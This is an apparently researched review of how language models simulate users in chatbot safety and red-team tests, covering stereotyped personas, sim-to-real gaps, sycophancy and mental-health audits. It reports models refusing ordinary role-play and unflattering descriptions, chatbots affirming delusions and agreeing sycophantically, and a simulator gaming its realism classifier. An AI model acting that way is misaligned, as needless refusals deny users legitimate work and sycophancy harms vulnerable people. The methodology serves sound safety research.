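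In another task, the simulated user had a private list of wishes for a trip. When the other speaker opened by asking how the user was, a real person and a base model both said they were fine, while the tuned model said it was in town for the day and wanted places with outdoor seating. Tuned models expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 wishes per message, compared with about one for base models and people. Part of the gap arose because the tuned models copied the list's wording, which made their wishes easier to count. But reciting a description at the first opportunity is also typical of caricature, and training a model to follow instructions plausibly encourages it to mention every item in a profile.

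These comparisons cover all of post-training, so they can't separate assistant training from safety training. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) come a little closer in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, which simulated populations with five pairs of small models. The models with preference training generally produced less variety between simulated individuals than their counterparts without it. But preference training usually rewards helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so this doesn't isolate safety training either.

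Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, one of Wang and colleagues' four models, provides better evidence. It had learned to follow instructions from examples without refusals or moralizing, and it flattened groups too. Safety training therefore isn't necessary for flattening, though it could still make flattening worse in other models.

Safety training could also distort personas by making a model reluctant to portray some people unflatteringly. *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans* (2026) argues that instruction tuning weakens or removes negative human traits, so simulations leave out people who have them. In a narrower test, *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models which group best fitted a description. For race, the models refused 13.6% of unflattering descriptions and 3.4% of flattering ones. For caste, they refused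 8.7% and 1.0%, while for social class the two rates were almost equal. When the models did answer, they nearly always chose the stereotypical group.

If generators behave the same way, the liars and bullies in a red-team test will come disproportionately from groups that the generator readily portrays badly. This is an inference from a fill-in-the-blank exercise. Kumar and colleagues blame safety training partly because the Grok models, which they regard as less aligned, rarely refused, but those models differ from the others in many other ways.

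The clearest individual cases are refusals. In Xiao and colleagues' study, one role-play model sometimes refused to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing policies against dehumanizing portrayals. This looks like an effect of safety training. The study also records a refusal to play a neurotic, disagreeable accountant, on the grounds that such a temperament didn't suit the career. A model learns to refuse in post-training, but it could have learned this stereotype about accountants at any stage.

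Current evidence can therefore show that post-training as a whole makes simulated people more alike, but not how much of that effect comes from safety training. The evidence on where the stereotypes come from is even weaker, because Kang and colleagues had their base models continue real conversations and never asked them to play members of a described group. To measure how much safety training contributes, a developer could have the released and helpful-only versions of its generator simulate the same 80 loan applicants and compare the average distance within each group.

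## How simulated users differ from real ones

Even a generator that plays a pensioner without stereotypes may write messages that few real pensioners would send. A real pensioner who wants to stop his blood-pressure tablets might type "can i stop my bp tablets", ignore the chatbot's questions, answer its warning with "nurse said its fine" and, three messages later, demand a yes or no. The generator is more likely to open with a tidy paragraph that gives his age, dose and reasons, so the chatbot can give a careful answer straight away. A test like that won't show the developer whether the chatbot would give in at the sixth curt message or misread a request that left out the dose.

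Many failures occur only when a user is terse, confused, persistent or angry over many turns. Most research comparing simulated users with real ones covers shop returns, flight bookings and coding, and it measures whether the chatbot finished the task, not whether it did harm. Any claim about how these differences affect safety tests is therefore an inference.

### People and simulators on the same tasks

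*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of simulated and real users. It uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which a chatbot acts as a customer-service agent for an airline or a shop and a language model normally plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues gave the customer's instructions to 451 paid participants instead and collected three conversations for each of 165 tasks. They then ran 31 simulators on the same tasks. GPT-5.2 was the agent in every conversation. The results for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, are typical of the simulators.

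| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a different approach or request | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wanted to return an air purifier and the agent asked for a name and ZIP code. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o wrote "Sure! My name is Daiki Johnson and my ZIP code is 80273", then added that it unfortunately couldn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns, while the person took eight. In another task, the agent pulled up the wrong flight booking. The person wrote "Wrong reservation" twice, whereas GPT-4o apologized and suggested something else the agent could do.

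The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators than with people, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". The benchmark's scoring is crude, since it only checks the final state of a database, and participants thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations scored as failures. But the scoring was the same for people and simulators, so it doesn't obviously explain the gap. The true gap could be even larger, because Zhou and colleagues used GPT-5 to discard conversations in which participants had role-played badly, and this may have removed some of the tersest people.

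Asking for more realistic behavior didn't solve the problem. On 50 of the tasks, the team told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, still well above the 11% for people on those tasks. Messages showing emotion also fell, from 1.3% to 0.7%, although the prompt had asked for more emotion. The simulator's score on the team's overall index of similarity to people dropped from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. *AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar failure with simulated search users, who wrote 37.5 words per message where real ones wrote 12.8. A classifier could still tell the model's sessions from real ones after the model was shown real users' terse messages.

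Describing the user in more detail may make simulated users more realistic. In a blind study by *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators judged its simulated users to be human 72% of the time and real users 75% of the time. But the study had only 16 transcripts of each kind, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Training a model on the user's side of the conversation

In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained a model, UserLM, to play the user, instead of prompting an assistant to do it. They used 343,951 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. For each conversation, GPT-4o wrote a short summary of what the user wanted, leaving out the details. UserLM learned to write the user's next message from that summary and the conversation so far, and to produce a marker where the real user had stopped replying.

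When opening messages from the same source were compared in pairs, the share of unique words was 94.55% for UserLM-8b, the larger version with 8 billion parameters, 94.01% for real people and 74.42% for GPT-4o. This measures only wording, which can vary a great deal among messages that ask for the same thing.

In another of their experiments, which is more relevant to red teaming, the user asks a question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and offers to help with something else. UserLM-8b kept to its original request in 94.65% of 2,000 cases and GPT-4o in 70.95%. Chatbots often decline a harmful request in much the same way, by suggesting a harmless alternative. If a simulated user accepts the alternative, it has abandoned the attack, and the judge will record a pass. The questions in this experiment were trivia, so the rates in a red-team test could be quite different.

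Naous and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 65 mathematics and programming tasks with simulated users. The assistant scored 74.6% when another copy of GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers consider the lower score a more realistic estimate of how the assistant would do with people.

Some of the drop may come from UserLM's own errors. It conveyed about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and it often added requirements, such as a ban on certain built-in functions. Real users also leave things out and change their minds, but none attempted these 65 tasks, so we don't know whether the score with real users would be closer to 57.4% or 74.6%. On τ-bench, the agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8b than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to UserLM-8b's weak grasp of instructions, and in some conversations it introduced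 itself as the customer-service agent.

Its successor, UserLM-2.0, addresses this weakness. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, first trained a model on real users' messages and then applied reinforcement learning. The reward for a conversation was

*r* = *r*(quality) × (*r*(coverage) + *r*(naturalness) + *r*(termination))

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or takes on the assistant's role, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the task that the user's messages convey. Termination rewards ending the conversation at the right moment. Naturalness is 1 if a small classifier, trained to tell real users from simulated ones, labels the messages as real. The team retrained this classifier every 25 steps, because a simulator trained against a fixed classifier soon settled into a narrow range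 of message lengths that were always labeled as real.

Gul and colleagues count a conversation as valid if it passes the quality check, conveys at least 80% of the task, ends properly and is classified as human by at least one of three detectors. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best previously released simulator and 6.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Of the real conversations, 80.2% were valid. Passing only one of three detectors is a lenient standard. A detector trained specifically to catch UserLM-2.0 gave the simulator's conversations a 9.4% chance of being real on average, compared with 96.4% for conversations by people.

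Simulated users can fool human judges. In *TRACER* (2026), annotators saw one real and one simulated conversation and had to pick the real one. They were right over 98% of the time when a general-purpose model played the user, but only 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing, when the model had been trained to simulate users.

Language models are poor at judging realism. When Gul and colleagues used a model's naturalness scores as a training reward, only 14.0% or 24.5% of the resulting conversations passed as human with at least one detector, depending on how they asked for the score. Without a naturalness reward, 42.0% did. Developers who ask a model whether their simulated users sound human may therefore be selecting for something other than realism.

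### Whether better assistants make worse simulators

*Flipping the Dialogue* states in its abstract that "better assistants yield worse simulators." Some of its evidence comes from perplexity scores, where lower is better. On real users' messages from a second dataset, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant had a perplexity of 36.29, compared with 20.80 for a related 1-billion-parameter assistant. The larger assistant was also the worse starting point for training a UserLM.

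GPT-4o also did worse than the smaller GPT-4o-mini in some ways. In one test, the simulated user asks a quiz question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A real user would be unlikely to give it. GPT-4o-mini stayed in the user's role 80.20% of the time, compared with 38.85% for GPT-4o, apparently because the stronger assistant tends to answer questions even when it is playing the user.

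The evidence that stronger assistants make worse user simulators comes from only two pairs of models, and GPT-4o beat GPT-4o-mini on three of the six measures in the same table, including how natural its messages sounded. In their discussion, Naous and colleagues say only that stronger assistants are "not necessarily" better simulators.

Later work supports the weaker version. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 simulators with real WildChat users, using 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model described how each user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and responded to answers. The team sorted the descriptions into 500 clusters and compared the share of real users in each cluster, *P*, with the share of simulated ones, *Q*, using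 the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P*(*c*) ln(*P*(*c*)/*M*(*c*)) + ½ Σ *Q*(*c*) ln(*Q*(*c*)/*M*(*c*)), where *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2

The score is zero when the two sets of shares match. Two groups of real users with similar goals scored 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.246 and 0.466, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.248 and 0.479. Among the models not trained as simulators, these strong assistants came closest to real users. But larger models did consistently better in only two of the families tested, so a developer can't assume that upgrading the generator will make its simulated users more realistic.

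Mehri and colleagues also looked at which clusters contained mostly real or mostly simulated users. In coding conversations, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely simulated users who wrote tersely, gave orders and treated the chatbot as a tool. It too often simulated users who greeted the chatbot, thanked it warmly and said goodbye.

Mixing two simulators sometimes helped. On writing, GPT-5.4 and UserLM-8b together scored 0.401, slightly better than either alone. But mixing Gemma 4 with Claude Haiku 4.5, which behaves much like it, scored worse than Gemma 4 alone. About 30% of simulator pairs were very similar, so a second generator may well have the same gaps as the first.

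### Simulated customers who keep listening

The participants in the τ-bench study had to pursue whatever goal the researchers gave them, so they couldn't show how people lose interest. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, instead drew on 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. Chen cut off the transcripts of a sample of 374 conversations at several points, had a Claude model write the parent's next message, and compared it with what the parent had written. Another model rated both messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

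Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of the real messages resisted the sale, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones, while 21.9% of the real messages weighed up the purchase, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones. For example, the simulated parent asked "How much?" where the real parent had written "Busy". On average, the simulator overstated parents' interest by 0.40 points for those who didn't pay and 0.09 points for those who did. A DeepSeek model gave nearly the same results.

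Chen then told the simulator that it could be uninterested, curt or impatient. Its error for parents who didn't pay fell to 0.10, but its messages for parents who did pay became 0.19 points too reluctant. A faithful simulator would have no error for either group, so Chen concludes that prompting only moves the error from one group to the other.

Judging the simulator separately against parents who left and parents who paid is too strict. The simulator has only the conversation so far, while real parents also know things they haven't said, such as whether they can afford the fee. Suppose half of the parents write "busy" and leave, while the other half ask the price and go on to pay. A perfect simulator would write each reply half the time, so it would look too keen compared with the parents who left and too reluctant compared with those who paid. Chen's simulator showed this pattern once its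 prompt allowed it to lose interest. The average error over both groups is a better guide. It fell from +0.24 to −0.04 with the new prompt, which suggests that the prompt worked rather well.

Without such a prompt, the error would matter in a test of whether a chatbot manipulates people. After a sales pitch, real parents considered the purchase 45.3% of the time and simulated parents 75.2%. A developer using simulated parents would seldom see how the chatbot responds to an outright refusal, which is when improper pressure would begin.

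### Users who push back too much

The newest models can be less agreeable than real people. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) used WildChat conversations in which the assistant had clearly challenged or endorsed one of the user's beliefs. Simulators wrote the user's next message, and a model judged whether that message pushed back by doubting, disputing or rejecting what the assistant had said, or by insisting on the user's own position.

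| Who wrote the next message | Pushed back after a challenge | Pushed back after an endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

The real users' rates are from the conversations given to GPT-6 Luna, and the rates were similar in the conversations the other models continued. The Claude models were given only 200 conversations, so their figures are less certain.

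Real users objected more when the assistant disagreed with them, while GPT-6 Luna objected just as often when the assistant agreed. Luna seems to have been checking facts. When the assistant endorsed a belief that a judge model considered wrong, Luna pushed back 58.1% of the time, compared with 12.2% for real users. In one conversation, the user argued that nothing can ever fall into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user then repeated the claim, whereas Luna, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong. GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 reacted to disagreement more like real users, but they pushed back far too often overall.

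Showing Luna examples of real replies brought its overall rate of pushback closer to people's but didn't make it respond to disagreement. Huang got better results with a prompt that told Luna to use only the knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. This raised the difference between its two rates to 12 percentage points, close to the 10 points for real users in the same sample. Most of the improvement came because Luna stopped correcting the beliefs it was supposed to hold. It disputed challenges that the judge model considered wrong almost as often as before.

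This affects tests of sycophancy. Huang points out that a simulator like Luna applies pressure mainly when the chatbot is wrong, so the test rewards getting facts right and barely measures whether the chatbot holds firm against an insistent user. The same tendency could spoil the blood-pressure test, because a generator playing a man who thinks his tablets are useless might concede after one good explanation. However, the measured difference between Luna and real users depends on the judge. GPT-6.1 Sol made the main judgments, and the difference nearly vanished when Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged 100 of the conversations.

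### Assistant training or refusal training

Assistant training is a likelier cause of most of the gap between simulated and real users than safety training. Most of these tasks contained nothing for a model to refuse, and no safety rule stops GPT-4o from typing a name and a ZIP code without a greeting. But assistant training rewards long, complete and courteous messages, and it rewards answering every question, even the model's own.

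A lack of anger in simulated users is harder to explain. A model could avoid saying "this is useless" because it was trained to be pleasant or because it was trained not to abuse people. Both kinds of training would give the same result, and none of these studies separates them.

Comparisons with base models narrow the cause to post-training, but not to a particular part of it. Naous and colleagues got better results when they trained UserLM from a base model than from its assistant version, at both sizes they tried. In a preliminary test on writing tasks, Mehri and colleagues found that a small Qwen 3.5 base model was somewhat closer to real users than its post-trained version, with scores of 0.557 and 0.609, but they compared only one pair of models on one kind of task. Chen also blames training for helpfulness but did not test a base model.

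Other results suggest that post-training isn't purely harmful to a simulator. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, the Llama base models predicted users' messages worse than the assistant versions did before either was trained on such messages, perhaps because the base models had been trained on few conversations in that format. UserLM-2.0, which started from an assistant model, fooled at least one detector 68.2% of the time even before its reinforcement learning, compared with 50.2% for the original UserLM-8b, although the two were trained on different selections of conversations. Training on real messages can apparently undo much of an assistant's manner.

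No published study appears to compare how the helpful-only and released versions of the same model play customers on the same τ-bench tasks. Without one, the fact that a helpful-only model refuses less is not enough reason to expect it to simulate users realistically.

### What real conversations can and cannot supply

Conversation logs are a good source for how people write to chatbots. In Gul and colleagues' data, real users revealed 56% of their task in the first message, while assistants prompted to play users revealed 70% to 77%. Simulators trained on logs learn to reveal the task more gradually, write short messages and leave abruptly.

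Making simulated users more realistic seems to have practical value. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained one assistant in conversation with a role-playing model and another with a simulator trained on real conversations from WildChat. In a test with 283 people, participants preferred the second assistant to the original 58.1% of the time, while the first did no better than the original. The study was about helpfulness, so it doesn't show that simulators trained on real conversations find more safety failures.

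Chat logs contain few of the users red-teamers most want to simulate. A kind of user who appears once in 10,000 conversations would appear about 34 times in UserLM's training set. In the original *WildChat* (2024) data, automatic filters marked 10.46% of users' messages as toxic, but one filter classed 88.51% of those it caught as sexual. If that share held for all the toxic messages, only about 1.2% of messages would be toxic in any other way. Many of the jailbreaks were exact copies of prompts already circulating online, so a simulator trained on them would mostly learn old attacks. *ShareChat* (2025) describes newer logs from five chatbot platforms, in which 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations contain toxic messages from users.

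Toxicity is also a poor measure of danger. The filters flag insults, threats and obscenity, so they catch a man swearing at a chatbot about a refund but miss a polite request for help poisoning someone. Gul and colleagues trained UserLM-2.0 only on conversations that WildChat marks as non-toxic, so its training data probably includes few users who lose their temper. The original UserLM may imitate such users more readily. Naous and colleagues warn that, because it started from a base model that had probably had no safety training, it could be more prone to toxic language than an assistant model, though this is partly an advantage for red-teaming.

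Describing a rare user in the prompt may not make up for the missing examples. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) notes that simulators trained on logs often copy human behavior better than prompted models but are harder to adapt to new kinds of user. A developer may therefore have to choose between an assistant that is too polite and wordy when it plays the poisoner and a log-trained simulator that types like a real person but strays from the poisoning scenario.

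A safety test also shouldn't aim to match the logs exactly. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that stress tests may need users who rarely appear in real data. Developers should decide how often each kind of user appears in the test, and use logs to learn how those users write. A company with many more conversations than WildChat contains could look for the rare users among its own customers, though Gul and colleagues warn that a simulator trained on people's messages may repeat their private information.

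Zhou and colleagues suggest running the full test with simulators, then having people complete a sample of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. In a red-team test, those people would have to play a poisoner or a fraudster. They would share one weakness with the simulators, because they too would only be imitating someone who really wants the help.

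## Simulating people in psychological distress

Developers simulate distressed users mainly because they can't ethically put a suicidal patient in front of an untested chatbot to see whether it makes things worse. Scripted messages harm nobody, but they don't change in response to the chatbot's replies. People can pretend to be patients, but Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) argue in *VERA-MH* that this is expensive and raises ethical questions of its own. Developers can't leave these users out of their tests, because 1.2 million people a week express suicidal intent or plans to ChatGPT, according to an OpenAI figure cited in the same paper.

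A safety-trained model might play a person in distress badly by having them seek help too readily, state their danger too plainly, or accept comfort too soon. Any of these faults would make the chatbot's task easier, since a person who announces a crisis and then agrees to call a helpline is about the simplest case a chatbot will handle. The evidence for these faults is uneven, and some of it suggests the opposite.

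### Thirty vulnerable users and nine chatbots

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou et al., 2026) describes a test called SIM-VAIL. Three psychiatrists wrote its user profiles, which cross five vulnerabilities with six aims. The vulnerabilities are depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of being abandoned. The aims are to get the chatbot to confirm a distorted belief, approve something risky, give quick reassurance, become a close companion, play down symptoms or admire an extreme state of mind.

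Claude Sonnet 4.5 used Petri, the auditing tool, to play each of the 30 users three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. Each conversation ended after ten exchanges, or earlier if Sonnet judged that the chatbot had failed. Claude Opus 4.5 then scored the chatbot's behavior from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

Scores were worst with psychosis and mania and best with OCD. They rose as conversations went on, and newer chatbots generally did better than older ones from the same company, except Grok. The same aim also carried different risks for different users. Chatbots showed little concerning behavior toward users with OCD unless those users wanted companionship or help with something risky. A test that varied only the requests would have missed these differences between users.

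The simulator played all 30 users without special prompting, so the test lost no users to refusals. But under the profiles' rules, users could not ask directly for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. The team reasonably wanted failures that came from the chatbot's own behavior, but this restriction also removed the requests that a simulator would be most likely to refuse to write.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also measured how much a single user message affects the chatbot's reply. In about 500 conversations, they took the message just before the chatbot's first seriously concerning reply and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite it to put less pressure on the chatbot, while keeping the same person, context and tone. They then regenerated the chatbot's reply to both versions, and the replies to the rewritten messages were consistently less concerning. A simulator that sanitizes the user's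 messages would presumably hide failures in the same way.

The choice of simulator may matter too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest chatbot, with an average score of 1.02 when Claude models played the user and judged the result. When GPT-5 did both jobs, Claude's score rose to 1.9. Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that Claude's good result didn't depend on being tested by related models, since 1.9 is still below the next-best chatbot's 3.02. But they retested only Claude, so they are comparing scores from different testers. GPT-5 also replaced both the user and the judge, so it's unclear whether the score rose because the simulated users were harder or because the judging was stricter.

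Weilnhammer and colleagues caution that their profiles only approximate psychiatric conditions and haven't been calibrated against real patients. They add that the simulated conversations may lack variety, and suggest treating the results as a lower bound on the risk. Real patients will surely bring out other kinds of failure, so this makes sense for the range of failures. It makes less sense for how often chatbots fail, because the simulator was set up to provoke failures and most patients aren't trying to do that.

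### Depressed patients who improve too quickly

To check whether simulated patients accept comfort too soon, researchers need human conversations for comparison. In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) used conversations about depression that people had acted out or produced as crowdsourced work. They had seven models play patients with matching profiles, using two existing frameworks for training counselors. PATIENT-Ψ gives the model a map of the patient's beliefs, emotions and behavior, based on cognitive behavioral therapy. Roleplay-doh gives it principles drawn from experts' feedback and has it check each reply against them and revise it. Another model played the counselor.

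The simulated patients improved much faster than the human ones. By about the third turn, most had stopped going over the same problem and begun to reflect on it or change their outlook. At each of the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human patients were still stuck on the problem. The simulated patients' messages were mostly negative at first and quickly became positive from about the fourth turn, while the human patients' moods varied more. At any turn, roughly 30% to 50% of the human patients wrote something emotionally neutral, which the simulated patients hardly ever did after their first message.

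Part of this difference could come from the counselor. The human patients had talked to people, while the simulated patients talked to a model that may have steered them toward solutions. Hoang and colleagues found the same pattern with a second counselor, but that was also a model. The human patients are an imperfect standard too, since actors and paid volunteers may not behave like seriously depressed people.

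Some evidence suggests that simulated patients are too ready for help. In *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025), counselors who practiced with a simulated patient found much of it realistic, but said it mostly resembled a motivated person who was ready to change. They wanted more resistance and ambivalence. Hoang and colleagues heard something similar from 20 mental health professionals, who said the less realistic patients explained themselves too well and proposed ways of coping too early.

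The evidence that simulated patients state their troubles too plainly is weaker. More of their messages contained at least one word or hesitation associated with depression. But their messages averaged between 64 and 319 words, depending on the model and framework, compared with 18 for the human patients, so they had more chances to include one. The human patients used more of these signs for a given amount of text.

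Hoang and colleagues combined five measures into a score from 0 to 100 for similarity to the human patients. The measures cover progress through the conversation, mood, variety of vocabulary, length, and signs of depression.

| Model playing the patient | PATIENT-Ψ | Roleplay-doh |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.80 | 52.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.62 | 55.72 |
| Qwen3 30B | 59.69 | 47.76 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.33 | 51.71 |
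| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.32 | 45.36 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 49.24 | 38.72 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.64 | 33.31 |

Hoang and colleagues conclude that the framework matters more than the model, but the scores support this only for model size. PATIENT-Ψ scored about 8 points higher than Roleplay-doh on average, while the larger and smaller models within the Llama and gpt-oss families differed by 3 to 6 points. The gap between the best and worst models was wider, at 15 points under one framework and 22 under the other. The Llama models averaged 56.3, the Qwen models 54.1 and the GPT models 44.1, so the choice of model family can matter at least as much as the choice of framework. A larger model doesn't always simulate a patient better, since the smaller gpt-oss model scored higher than the larger one under both frameworks and the smaller Llama did so under one.

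These frameworks train counselors, so a red-team simulator may behave differently. SIM-VAIL told its simulator to stay in character and keep looking for failures, which probably makes the simulated person less likely to recover early. No one appears to have applied Hoang and colleagues' measures to red-team transcripts, so it isn't known how well that instruction works.

### Questionnaires and clinicians' ratings

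The most favorable evidence comes from Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*. They simulated 15 people with alcohol use disorder, covering five types of drinker from earlier survey research, each at three levels of readiness to change. Gemini 2.5 Pro played the patients. Before each reply, it inferred how the patient would take the chatbot therapist's words, then updated ten ratings, including hopelessness and craving, on a scale from 1 to 5. Patients could have up to four weekly sessions, and a model generated events between sessions, so a patient could get worse because of something the chatbot had said days earlier. Over 369 sessions, the team found that some chatbots affirmed patients' delusions and others failed to calm a suicidal crisis.

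To validate the simulated patients, Steenstra and colleagues had each one complete clinical questionnaires and compared the answers with the traits they had assigned. The correlation was 0.97 for hopelessness, 0.83 for craving and 0.61 for negative beliefs about oneself. However, the model had the patient's full description and starting ratings in its prompt when it answered. If a patient described as very hopeless reports hopelessness, this shows that the model understood the questionnaire. It is little evidence that the patient will sound hopeless in conversation, and no evidence that real drinkers talk that way.

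The clinicians' ratings are more informative. Six professionals and three students read 30 first sessions between them and rated the patients' realism at 3.77 out of 5 on average. The patients scored 4.00 for responding naturally and 3.47 for passing for a real patient. The team tested the average against the neutral midpoint of 3, which is a low bar for a simulated patient. Some readers were reminded of their own clients, while one compared a patient's lines to "a dramatic Disney movie" and another objected to clinical jargon.

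The most common mismatch was a patient described as ready to change who sounded hopeless. The fault in *PSI-Bench* was the opposite, so models don't always make their patients too cheerful. The instructions matter, and a simulator told to keep rating its own hopelessness may well exaggerate it.

Steenstra and colleagues also included a deliberately cruel therapist, and every simulated patient assigned to it quit treatment after one session, which one reader found sensible. Some real people would probably have gone back, especially those who already believed they deserved to be treated that way, and these simulations can't show how a second session would have affected them.

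SIM-VAIL's ratings were higher, but its raters had less information. Twenty-seven doctors gave its user messages an average of 4.15 out of 5 and called only 1% of them clearly artificial. Each doctor saw one message and the chatbot's reply at a time, in random order, so they couldn't notice if a user recovered too fast or if 30 users sounded alike. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist.

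Belli and colleagues doubt that there is a clear standard for ratings like these. Their own test, VERA-MH, uses 100 simulated users with different levels of suicide risk, and clinicians have rated its conversations for realism. But clinicians mostly know how people talk in therapy, and people are usually much more direct with chatbots. A clinician might therefore mark down a blunt message that is normal in a chatbot conversation. This directness also weakens the suspicion that simulated users state their danger too plainly, because some real users state it just as plainly.

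Belli and colleagues' early simulators were as wordy and polite as the simulated customers described earlier. After the team told the simulators to match the persona's manner and to leave if the chatbot stopped being useful, many left in apparent frustration. That sounds more like real users, but the team doesn't report how often real users leave.

Belli and colleagues also warn that a simulator may reproduce harmful stereotypes, especially for people who belong to several minority groups. A caricature might get a good realism rating because it matches what the rater expects. To reduce the risk, they gave their personas no race and withheld the personas' names from the simulator. As a result, the test can't measure whether a chatbot responds worse to a suicidal user who mentions being Black.

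### Experts and simulators looking for the same failures

Researchers can also check whether a simulator finds the same failures as an expert playing the patient. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) examines how chatbots respond as a user's delusion develops over a long conversation. According to 404 Media, a technology news site, the user believed that reality was a computer simulation, and the team tested five chatbots at the first message, after 50 turns and after all 116. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini showed the most risk, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did better.

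Conversations of that length take experts a lot of time. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the expert's part. One model, the Observer, draws a network of a patient's thoughts, feelings, behavior, bodily sensations and outside triggers, with arrows showing what leads to what. For example, anxiety might make a patient avoid talking about her problems, which isolates her and makes the anxiety worse. A second model, the Actor, plays the patient from this network, with some links hidden until the conversation brings them out. To train the Actor, the team had the Observer redraw the network from each finished conversation, and favored the conversations whose redrawn network best matched the original.

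Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed SimAI and three other simulators. They rated SimAI the most authentic, with an average of 4.60 out of 5, and praised short, exhausted answers such as "Numb". They rated it below the best rival for staying in role (3.87 versus 4.47) and for challenging the counselor (3.63 versus 3.90). The network itself added only a little variety. The untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, given only the written profile, scored 0.33 on a measure of how much answers differed in meaning across repeated simulations of the same patient, and the full system scored 0.39.

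SimAI's training could make it worse at simulating guarded patients. The training favors conversations from which a reader can reconstruct the patient's psychology, and a person with something to hide reveals little. Li and colleagues told the Actor not to state the network outright. They say SimAI still needs to be checked against long-term records of real people.

Li and colleagues then ran long conversations between 42 simulated users and three chatbots, and scored the conversations with Nicholls and colleagues' method. GPT-4o was again among the riskiest and Claude Opus 4.5 among the safest, with Gemini 3 Pro in between. They report that the failures closely matched those that experts had found. Chatbots agreed too readily with harmful reasoning, misrepresented what they could do, and gave bad advice on how to act. SIM-VAIL's results are consistent with this, since the chatbots it tested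 did badly with psychosis and got worse as the conversation went on, though its conversations stopped after ten exchanges.

This is decent evidence that simulated users can find the more obvious failures. GPT-4o's tendency to agree may be so strong that almost any simulation of a deluded user, even a crude one, would expose it. Measuring what the simulator leaves out would require a list of the failures that experts found and it missed, but Li and colleagues report only the overlap.

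Researchers at Stanford avoid simulation by replaying real conversations from people who had experienced delusions. Their test, DelusionEval, gives a chatbot the transcript up to one of the user's messages and records its reply, then moves to the next message in the original transcript. Every chatbot they tested showed less delusional and sycophantic behavior than the one in the original conversation, but none was free of it. Because the user's messages are fixed, the test can't show whether a better reply would have helped. Comparing simulated users with these transcripts would be a stricter test than comparing them with acted patients.

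### Whether safety training is the cause

Hoang and colleagues write that safety training limits a model's ability to imitate depressed speech, citing *Eeyore* (Liu, Brie and colleagues, 2025). *Eeyore* argues that training a model to be positive, supportive and safe limits how well prompting can make it sound depressed, but its experiment doesn't test this claim. The team trained the released Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on 3,042 conversations between people about depression, then on preferences from models and experts. Fifteen counselors and psychology students rated the resulting model above two simulators built on GPT-4o on all five measures, though not every difference was statistically significant.

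The comparison shows that a safety-trained model can learn to play a depressed person better than a larger model does with prompts alone. It can't show what safety training did, because Llama had been through it too. The biggest gains were in expressing emotion subtly and in avoiding the long, polished answers typical of AI. As with the simulated customers, that polish probably comes from assistant training.

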